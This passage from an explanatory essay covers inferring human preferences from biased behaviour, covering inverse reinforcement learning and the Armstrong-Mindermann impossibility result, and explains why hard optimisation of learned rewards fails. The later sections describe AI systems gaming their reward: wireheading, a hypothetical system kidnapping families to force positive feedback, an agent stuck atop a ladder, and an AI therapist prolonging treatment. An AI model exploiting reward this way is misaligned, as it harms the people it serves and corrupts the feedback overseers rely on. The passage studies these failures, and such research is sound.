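This doubt should not extend to every preference. Experimenters produce reversals by offering closely matched options, such as bets of almost equal worth or faces of similar attractiveness. Hardly anyone would prefer £10 to £20, however the choice was worded, or fail to notice that a photograph of their spouse had been swapped for one of a stranger. People probably have firm preferences about large differences and things they know well, and improvise about much of the rest. Present bias is harder to classify. Both the plan and the urge to abandon it can be stable, recurring every week, so the problem may be that the person has two conflicting goals.

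### Saving thought

Some apparent errors might be neither mistakes nor inventions. Thinking takes time and effort, and a person who worked out the best possible drink every afternoon would be wasting her life. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths (2020) call a way of deciding *resource-rational* if it does best once the cost of thinking is taken off:

net worth = average worth of the resulting choices − cost of reaching them

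Suppose the dieter could compare every drink in the machine. On average this would get her a drink worth 10, but the effort would take away 2, leaving 8. Pressing yesterday's button takes no effort and gets her a drink worth 9. She is right to keep the habit even though it will sometimes give her the wrong drink, but an observer who ignored the effort of comparing would record it as a bias.

Lieder and Griffiths explain many well-known biases in this way. For example, people overestimate the chance of extreme events. But someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes before deciding does well to include the extreme ones, because they matter most to whether the decision is good. The peak-end rule might be justified similarly, as a summary that takes little effort and usually ranks experiences correctly.

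The theory can make almost any blunder look optimal if researchers are free to choose how heavily it penalises mental effort. It therefore needs tests that measure what each strategy is worth, and at least one such test has counted against it. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) showed people sequences of seven numbers and defined the worth of each sequence as its average. Some participants did not know until afterwards whether they would have to recall the numbers or bid for the sequence. They seem to have tried to memorise the numbers and keep a running average at the same time, which made their recall worse. They earned about 40 credits on the bidding task. Mason and colleagues estimate from a simulation that they would have earned about 49 if they had only memorised the numbers and then worked out a bid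 from those they remembered. The participants therefore appear to have earned less by doing extra mental work.

Choosing to repeat the longer cold-water trial is also hard to defend as a way to save mental effort. It takes little thought to remember that the longer trial was the shorter one plus half a minute of pain, and many of the students who chose it had the information they needed. It is plausible that people follow a general habit of consulting their memories, and that the habit serves them well even if it fails in an experiment designed to defeat it. Showing that it works often enough would take a survey of ordinary decisions.

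Resource rationality also assumes that the options have some worth to the person that does not depend on how she chooses between them. The dieter's drinks have such worth if she likes some of them better than others. If the participants in the face experiment had no preference before they chose, their thinking could not have been an efficient way to satisfy one, and the first term of the formula would be undefined.

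## Can a consistent set of preferences be recovered from biased behaviour?

If the dieter does have stable preferences but acts on them imperfectly, someone who watched her for long enough might hope to work out what she wants by allowing for her mistakes. This would help anyone building a machine to serve her, because she could never write down everything she cares about.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early formulation of the inverse method in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which links the method to a similar one in economics, they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function that would make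 them behave successfully. A machine that only copied the dieter would repeat her mistakes and have nothing to copy in a new situation. A machine that inferred that she goes to the corner shop for milk could find her milk in another town.

### Noise and temptation

Nobody chooses perfectly, so most of these methods assume that people choose better options more often:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a))

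Here P(a) is the probability of taking action a, and Q(a) is the value of that action, the total reward it should bring now and later. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β of present bias. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 1, she picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other, and 95 per cent of the time when it is worth 3 more. As β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

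This works well if her errors are random, but they may be systematic. Suppose a can gives the dieter 6 units of pleasure today and 8 units of displeasure tomorrow, from sluggishness and regret. Buying it is worth −2 by her own considered standard, and walking past is worth 0. But at the vending machine, present bias halves the weight she gives to tomorrow's displeasure, so she acts as if buying were worth 6 − 4 = 2. With β at 1, she buys a can on 88 per cent of days.

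An observer who allows only for random error will conclude that buying the can is worth 2 more to her than walking past, when it is actually worth 2 less. Watching for longer makes him more confident, because he assumes that someone who valued the can at −2 would seldom buy it. On that assumption, nine purchases in ten days favour +2 over −2 by almost nine million to one. If he wants to help her, he will fill her fridge with cans that she would be better off without.

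He could do better by also watching her on Sundays, when she can order a can for Monday. Both the pleasure and the cost are then in the future, so present bias halves both, and ordering seems worth half of −2, or −1. She orders 27 per cent of the time. An observer who knows exactly how her present bias works now has two equations:

pleasure − ½ × cost = 2

½ × (pleasure − cost) = −1

The only solution is a pleasure of 6 and a cost of 8, which is correct. But the observer reached this answer by assuming present bias. Another observer might assume that she is as rational at the machine as on Sunday, and that she likes buying cans on the spot and dislikes ordering them in advance, which fits her behaviour just as well.

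### Many explanations for the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. It describes a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, errors included. An observer sees only the behaviour, so any planner and reward function that together produce exactly that behaviour are a possible explanation.

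Any reward function can be part of an explanation of a person's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores reward and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Under this pair, every choice she makes is optimal. If both the planner and the reward function change sign, so that she always seeks the smallest immediate reward and gets −1 for whatever she does, the behaviour is the same.

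The dieter's two habits, buying at the machine and mostly not ordering on Sunday, have at least these explanations:

| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | A can gives 6 and costs 8 the next day | Keep cans away from her |
| Rational | Buying on the spot gives 2, ordering ahead costs 1 | Sell her cans on the spot |
| Perverse | Buying on the spot costs 2, ordering ahead gives 1 | Place an order for her every Sunday |
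| Ignores reward | Anything | Anything |

More observation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the explanations still fit equally well because they all predict the same behaviour. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. And if a person is known to be rational, an observer can learn what she wants by watching her in enough different environments.

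Asking her what she wants doesn't get around the proof either, because speech is behaviour too. When she says she wishes she hadn't bought the can, her planner might be making her say the opposite of what she wants. This explanation is absurd, but the observer needs some reason beyond her behaviour to reject it.

An observer with no such reason can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever a machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Suppose one of two buttons gives a person a reward of 1 and the other gives her −1, and the machine has no idea which is which. If it picks the wrong one, she gets 2 less than the better button would have given her. If it tosses a coin, she loses half of that on average, and no strategy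 guarantees a smaller average loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help recover the dieter's preferences. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that explain the dieter must together contain enough information to generate all her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The planner that ignores reward is barely longer than that, because it is just the behaviour with a short instruction attached.

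A sensible explanation, one that a thoughtful friend would accept, probably has to contain more, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they offered for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need every such detail and a judgement of how much of her behaviour is error. People disagree about these judgements, across and within cultures, and sometimes change their own minds.

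Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long, the planner that ignores reward takes 1,000,100 bits, and the sensible explanation takes 1,010,000. The usual way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. The sensible explanation then starts out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the absurd one, and no evidence can change this ratio because both predict the same behaviour.

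The claim that a sensible explanation needs so much extra information is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. If the brain really does contain a reward function and a separate system that plans, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain both as separate parts, and picking them out might take very little extra information. (Length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.) But simplicity still couldn't rule out the perverse version of the sensible explanation, which is only two minus signs longer. Finding the brain's reward function also wouldn't be enough to determine what the dieter wants, because it rewards sugar and she would rather it didn't.

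Looking inside a person can still rule out some explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that he can beat only with two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in. She might want his money and be relying on the odds, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, and her choice fits both. Reading the program she runs could show which goal she has, if the program for winning money used the cards and the one for flattering Bob used his behaviour. Because neurons aren't labelled, someone studying a real Alice would first have to work out which activity in her brain represented the cards.

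In practice one would just watch Alice when she knew what Bob was holding. That works because everybody assumes she isn't trying to thwart herself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. These assumptions limit which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot establish them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

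Even mild manipulation is hard to identify from behaviour alone. When a shopper buys something after seeing a manipulative advert, the advert may have changed her preferences, or it may have disrupted her planner, the process that turns her preferences into choices. An observer can't tell which without a prior view of what she wanted.

The theorem shows that someone has to supply assumptions to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and that accurate predictions don't show whether those assumptions were right. People may still have preferences, and it may still be possible to find out what they are.

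### Building in the bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) explicitly lists possible errors. Its program assumes that a person may have false beliefs, may choose somewhat randomly, and may discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which produces the same sort of reversals as present bias. She may be naive about this and expect to stick to her plans, or sophisticated and foresee that she won't. The program calculates how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and errors would be to produce the observed behaviour, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

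In their example, people walk through a small town looking for lunch. Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Alice looks naive and Beth sophisticated. Beth's detour is hard to explain as random error, but it makes sense if she is avoiding temptation.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three of one person's lunch choices. She chose doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The program estimated a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. A version that allowed only for random error inferred that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 human judges shown the same choices, 54 per cent said she prefers the café.

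The close match between 59 and 54 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges' figure has a margin of error of 7 points and they may have been evenly split. It does show that people don't just count choices, since someone who did would have said doughnuts. In another experiment, people who had already seen Alice choose the café twice rated temptation highest as the explanation for her stop at the doughnut shop. Without that background, explanations based on false beliefs or a taste for that particular shop were more common. But the judges' opinions don't measure what anyone in the town wanted. A program that agrees with them has captured the normative assumptions that people share, which may be the most anyone can ask of it, but those assumptions could be mistaken.

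When a program infers preferences from behaviour, assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that models impatience as the only bias might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

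### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead of choosing it in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out in general, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that she is close to rational or that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated walkers in small mazes with seven good or bad squares. Some walkers were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and some also moved partly at random. A neural network learned how each kind of walker planned and then inferred that walker's goals. The researchers scored the inferred goals by the share of the maximum true reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for those goals.

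| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67% |
| Network that assumes random errors only | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner, assuming near-rationality | about 85% |
| Network that learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Exact planning that assumes rationality | 72% |

Learning the bias beat both standard assumptions. Shah and colleagues are still fairly pessimistic, because a neural network plans only approximately. Exact planning scored 98 per cent with a perfectly rational walker, while their learning methods scored about 87. Exact planning also won with every walker that was biased but not random, scoring between 88 and 99 per cent although its assumption was false. However, its score fell to 9 per cent with two of the random walkers, which is why its average is so low. Real people are biased and noisy,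 so these results seem to me more favourable to learning than Shah and colleagues suggest in their summary. However, an exact planner that allowed for noise might do better still.

A further result illustrates the impossibility theorem. When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption of near-rationality, one version of the program predicted a rational walker's moves in new mazes with 72 per cent accuracy, against 64 or less for the others. Yet the goals it had inferred were the least accurate of any version, and planning for them collected only about 3 per cent of the possible reward, so choosing a version by its predictions would have selected the worst one for inferring goals.

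*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) relies even more on known goals. It trains a program to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, however flawed, using examples where the reward function is already known. Such examples are easy to get from simulated walkers, but getting them from people means first inferring their preferences from biased behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that experimenters who wanted to check a program against real people would also have to infer what those people wanted, and would never find out if they were wrong about the biases involved.

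### When errors are informative

Chan and colleagues also used simulated people, to test how much each kind of irrationality hides the reward function. They started from the standard equation for the value of a state, the maximum over actions of the average of r + γV(next), and altered one part at a time. Changing the probabilities gave an optimist or a pessimist, changing γ gave a short-sighted person, and replacing the maximum with the exp(βQ) rule gave a noisy one. They then measured how well an observer who knew the correct planner could infer the reward function.

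In small randomly generated worlds, every type of irrationality except one modelled on loss aversion revealed more about people's preferences than perfect rationality did, at some strength and given enough data. The researchers had expected perfect rationality to reveal the most. The reason is easiest to see with noise. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to cola always takes the tea, however strongly she prefers it. Someone with β at 1 takes the tea 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more to her than cola and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 more, so how often she takes the cola by mistake reveals how strongly she prefers tea.

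Short-sightedness can similarly help an observer infer a driver's preferences. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed she preferred. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes swerve off the road to overtake, but only if she cared enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the right reward function out of four, while watching the far-sighted driver gave almost none.

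All this requires the observer to have the right planner. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treated biased people as merely noisy often did worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept his initial guess, as happened with the dieter's cans. An observer who assumed the right type of bias often did much better, even if he had its strength wrong. So a rough psychological theory may help a lot if it is about the right bias. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who deny only that an observer can tell from behaviour which planner is right.

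*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the search for biases to errors that arise from what people attend to. Two papers from 2026 concern language models. Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that score highly under a second model, trained to predict human ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β according to the responses a person is rating. Earlier methods lowered β for a whole type of situation, and so also discounted raters who had avoided the bias.

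Lowering β makes a program learn less from a suspect rating but doesn't correct the rating. Suppose a rater picks an answer and the program has no other information. If β is 1, the odds that the chosen answer is 2 units better rather than 2 units worse are 7.4 to 1. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.2 to 1. The odds still favour the chosen answer at any β above zero.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a user with confirmation bias, whose experiences therefore seem to support what she already believes. In this model, no amount of passive observation can separate the bias from her preferences, because the distortion is permanent. The system can separate them if it can intervene by offering her a series of options that carry no reward, presumably because any reward she seems to get from them must come from the bias. This method again relies on knowing what someone wants in some tasks,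 in this case on being right that the options are worth nothing to her.

### Predicting values from other values

Even a perfect account of the dieter's behaviour would cover only situations she has been in or can easily imagine. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. He would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never shown this by running away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would hate it too, because people value their health and scorpions threaten it.

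He proposes that machines should reason in the same way, treating many values as means to others. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its own intrinsic worth plus the difference it makes to the expected value of everything else. Take a woman called Miriam who gets a flu jab. Say that flu is worth −10 to her, that she thinks the jab cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 8, and that a sore arm costs 0.2:

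value of the jab = −0.2 + (0.20 − 0.08) × 10 = 1

A flu jab has value to someone because it helps her avoid flu, and it would lose that value if she found out that she was immune. A crude inverse reinforcement learner that observed her getting the jab might wrongly conclude that being vaccinated is itself rewarding. A learner that inferred why she wanted the jab could also predict that she would welcome other ways of avoiding flu.

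This lets a machine predict how people would react to disasters that have never happened, even though their past behaviour can't have shown those reactions. But the machine still needs to know what people value for its own sake, and the method assumes that their values fit together sensibly. If Miriam underestimates her risk, a machine that assumes her estimate is right will conclude that she hardly minds flu. If someone wants to smoke only because she believes it is harmless, De Font-Reaulx isn't sure whether a machine should help her to smoke or do what she would want if she knew better.

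### Keeping only the choices that never reverse

Economists have a version of the same problem, because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer. Bernheim and Rangel (*Beyond Revealed Preference*, 2008) try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. They argue that people's choices can guide a government simply because they are choices, whatever lies behind them. When a person's choices conflict, they rely only on the comparisons where the choices agree. They call one option *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when both are available.

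They allow for conditions that affect a choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the wording of the question or the time at which she answers it. Suppose the dieter ranks three drinks like this:

| When she chooses | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday, for Monday | Water | Cold cola | Warm cola |
| On Monday, at the machine | Cold cola | Water | Warm cola |

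She never takes warm cola when water or cold cola is available, so both are unambiguously better than warm cola. The criterion does not rank water against cold cola, because her choice between them reverses.

A dealer can't exploit this criterion as he could exploit circular preferences. The woman who takes iced tea over lemonade, lemonade over cola, and cola over iced tea still has to take something when offered all three. If she takes lemonade, she has chosen it while iced tea was available, so iced tea is no longer unambiguously better than lemonade, and the circle is broken. Choosing either of the other drinks would also break it. However, the criterion leaves gaps in the ranking. Lemonade is still unambiguously better than cola, and cola is still unambiguously better than iced tea, but it doesn't follow that lemonade is unambiguously better than iced tea.

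The criterion doesn't resolve the dieter's choice about the cold cola, where she most needs help. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard some choices as a poor guide to welfare, such as those made in confusion. Discarding her choices at the machine would favour water. But they also describe the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. On that view, the economist should discard her Sunday choices instead. They accept that the pattern of her choices can't settle which view is right, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion about planners.

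The criterion also depends on the normative assumption that an unreversed choice should be respected. That assumption alone rules out the perverse planner. It also means that a mistake someone makes every time, and so never reverses, counts as a preference unless somebody decides to discard those choices.

### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Many behavioural economists treat a person's inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes every person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology distorts this agent's choices. They see no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

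In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back typically wanted at least $7.12 for it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, typically valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so something has gone wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct price.

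In another example, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Basing next week's snack on today's hunger is inconsistent, but that doesn't make the healthy snack the right choice.

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that the right choice is the one a person would make if she could reason perfectly. Joe, an ordinary man, is more likely to take cream cake from a cafeteria counter if it is at the front. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. These abilities don't determine how much he likes cake. If he has no strong reason to take it or leave it, its position might still affect his choice without any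 error in his reasoning.

They accept that people sometimes make mistakes. Some households pay too much for energy because tariffs are complicated, even though every supplier sells the same product. These households would clearly rather pay less. The students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial made a similar mistake. In both cases, we can identify the mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on how the question was asked.

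*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends reconstructing people's preferences by distinguishing two kinds of rationality, one in how a person reasons and the other in how well her attitudes fit together. An economist can ask what a consistent version of someone's preferences would look like without assuming that any part of her already has them. This seems to answer the objection that reconstruction relies on bad psychology. But it doesn't by itself determine which consistent preferences to choose, since a student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or $5.

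A partial ranking can be recovered. Infante and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to the dieter's preference for cold cola over warm, because that preference doesn't depend on an inner agent or on a theory of her errors. Where there is an independent standard, as with the energy bills, a machine can also correct mistakes. Bias-aware inference can extend the ranking if people endorse its assumptions, and they might well agree that the dieter's Sunday choices count for more. But students might have no single true price for the mug, however good the inference. If so, a program that reported one would have invented it, though it could still predict their behaviour very accurately.

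## Why does hard optimisation of human reward or preference go wrong?

Suppose a program has watched the dieter for a year and, after allowing for her mistakes, formed a fairly good estimate of what she wants. She would probably be pleased if her phone used the estimate to suggest a drink. She might be much less pleased if a powerful machine searched through everything it could do and then did whatever the estimate scored highest.

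This can go wrong in three ways, which people often confuse. If the machine's target is her reward signal, its best plan is to put an electrode in her brain. If its target is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity such as her ratings that stands in for what she wants, it will tend to find drinks that she rates more highly than they deserve. And if it scores itself by her preferences, it can raise its score by changing them. Better measurement helps only with the proxy, because the electrode really does raise her reward signal, and she may report her changed tastes with perfect accuracy.

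### Maximising the reward signal

Suppose the best drink in the world gives the dieter a reward of 10 at each sip, and an electrode gives her 100 for as long as the current is on. No plan that involves drinks can match that reward. Making her reward function also respond to her friends, her health and her work wouldn't help, because each of them only adds to a number that the current can raise directly.

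An AI system trained by reward has a reward signal of its own, and could go wrong in the same way if it came to want a high signal. Turner argued that reward usually trains other desires instead. Byrnes is less reassured, because the training continues. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he points out that every update makes a system's desires match its reward function slightly more closely, including where that function rewards something nobody wanted. For example, if the reward function includes people's feedback, the system could score well by kidnapping those people's families to force them to give positive feedback. Byrnes treats wireheading as a special case of exploiting such flaws.

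People can resist wireheading by staying away from electrodes that stimulate their reward system, but a machine built to maximise a person's reward signal would have no reason to avoid using them.

### Selecting for errors

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it. The simplest explanation is statistical. Suppose a machine scores thousands of drinks and picks the one with the highest score, where each score is the drink's true value to the dieter plus an error. The chosen drink is probably good, but the machine has probably also overrated it, because a high true value and a large positive error both raise the score.

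How much this matters depends on the errors. Suppose value and error are independent, average zero and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, the expected true value is half the score. A drink that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and a drink that scores 10 is worth 5. As the machine searches harder, the scores of the drinks it finds exceed their true value by more, but the drinks still get better on average, so the dieter would want it to search as hard as it could.

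The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the errors are normal for 999 drinks in 1,000. For the remaining drink something has gone badly wrong with the rating, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². With both variances set to 1, the expected true values are:

| Score | If all errors are normal | With one wild error in a thousand |
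|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A score of 10 is about half a million times more likely to come from a wild error than from a very good drink with an ordinary error. A score caused by a wild error carries almost no information about the drink, so the drink's expected value falls back towards the average of zero. A developer who tested the machine on drinks that scored up to 4 would see no difference between the two columns.

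### A penalty for drifting too far

In RLHF, the model that predicts human ratings makes errors. Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for drifting away from its original behaviour, and train it to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. It is zero if nothing has changed.

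*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's output scores above t with probability 1/t², so one output in a million scores above 1,000. If the trained model produces such outputs one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. It can get a similar gain at a much lower KL divergence by producing higher-scoring outputs less often. One in a trillion of the original model's outputs scores above a million. If the trained model produces these one time in 100,000, its average score also rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015.

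A model can therefore reach any average score with almost no penalty. If the extreme scores are errors, users get what the original model would have given them, plus occasional nonsense that the scoring model rates very highly. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty doesn't rule out this strategy, not that training will find it.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real scoring models, by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for unusually high-scoring ones. The results mostly suggested light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The search found no text worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so one with a wildly wrong score could still exist.

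Kwa and colleagues conclude that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit when value and error are independent and both light-tailed. But in experiments with similar scoring models, hard optimisation eventually made outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of the value. For example, if the dieter's ratings are exactly right for very good and very bad drinks but erratic for middling ones, nearly all the most extreme scores will belong to middling drinks, even though none of the errors has a heavy tail.

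### The over-optimisation curve

In those experiments, Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used a large scoring model in place of people and defined its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller scoring models on the labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models.

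They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of about log n − 1 when n is large. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the true score:

best of n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the scoring model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. If, for illustration, a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The gain is back to zero at d = 4, so the highest-scoring of 24 million answers would be no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues didn't test that many, but they chose the curve's form using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

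Bigger scoring models and more data raised the peak in true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scoring models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model made little difference to where the peak came. In these experiments, the penalty for drifting had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings.

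All this used models from the GPT-3 generation, and a scoring model in place of people. Later work has found the same shape elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate scoring model. (A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula shouldn't carry much weight.)

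Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply what Gao and colleagues could not, a rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. They treat training as choosing among answers whose true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Whatever method one uses,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

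where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning behind the data limit is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by less than 40 per cent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, this kind of growth accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

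The rule suggests that K should grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, because optimising further brings no benefit. It doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. In Aouad and colleagues' model, quality under a well-chosen scoring rule levels off however hard one optimises. Similarly, true value keeps rising when all the errors are normal. The falls that Gao and colleagues saw must come from something these models leave out, plausibly errors that depend on the value.

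### Means mistaken for ends

Errors in a learned reward function can be systematic. People often choose things because of what they lead to, and a reward function learned from those choices may reward the things for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can make the optimised plan as bad as possible.

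Their example has three states, which we can picture as kinds of week in a woman's year. An ordinary week has a reward of 0, a week of packing has a reward of −1, and a week's holiday has a reward of 20. On average, 50 ordinary weeks pass before she can get away. She then packs, takes the holiday and returns to ordinary weeks. She could also stay in the packing week for as long as she liked, though she would never want to. She does best by taking the holiday whenever she can, which gives her an average total of 19 every 52 weeks, or about 0.37 a week.

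The packing week gives little reward but has a high value, because a holiday comes next. Suppose a program's estimate of her reward function is 92 per cent reward and 8 per cent value:

| Week | True reward | Value, compared with an ordinary week | Reward as the program learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packing | −1 | 18.3 | 0.54 |
| Holiday | 20 | 19.6 | 19.97 |

A machine that maximises the learned rewards will keep her packing for ever, even though those rewards look excellent. In them, the holiday is still by far the best week, and the only visible mistake is that packing is mildly pleasant. Under the learned rewards, packing gives 0.54 a week, while the yearly cycle gives 20.5 every 52 weeks, or 0.39 a week. Under her true rewards, packing for ever gives −1 a week, the worst possible average.

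A common way of learning from human choices produces far more than 8 per cent confusion. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the program assumes she picked the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if she instead judged the clips by where they were heading, and the clips are one step long, the program will learn her value function and treat it as her reward function. In the holiday example, the machine then traps her in the packing week if the holiday is worth more than about 1.02. The holiday has to be worth more than 1 to outweigh the packing, so this happens in practically every case in which she would want to go.

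Optimisation goes wrong in this example because the good state is hard to return to and a state that leads to it is easy to stay in. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features. To finish a level, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key, and finishing ends the game. When Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function in 2018, it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A good therapist begins by asking a patient to hold off washing for a minute. A program that learned from transcripts might reward those short abstentions and keep asking for them indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward.

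The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. But it is easy to confuse means with ends, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of the flu jab. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of where it ends, and to learn reward and value separately. This is still an assumption about the planner, though a better one. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone will separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example even a little confusion is enough for optimisation to go wrong.

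### Changing the person

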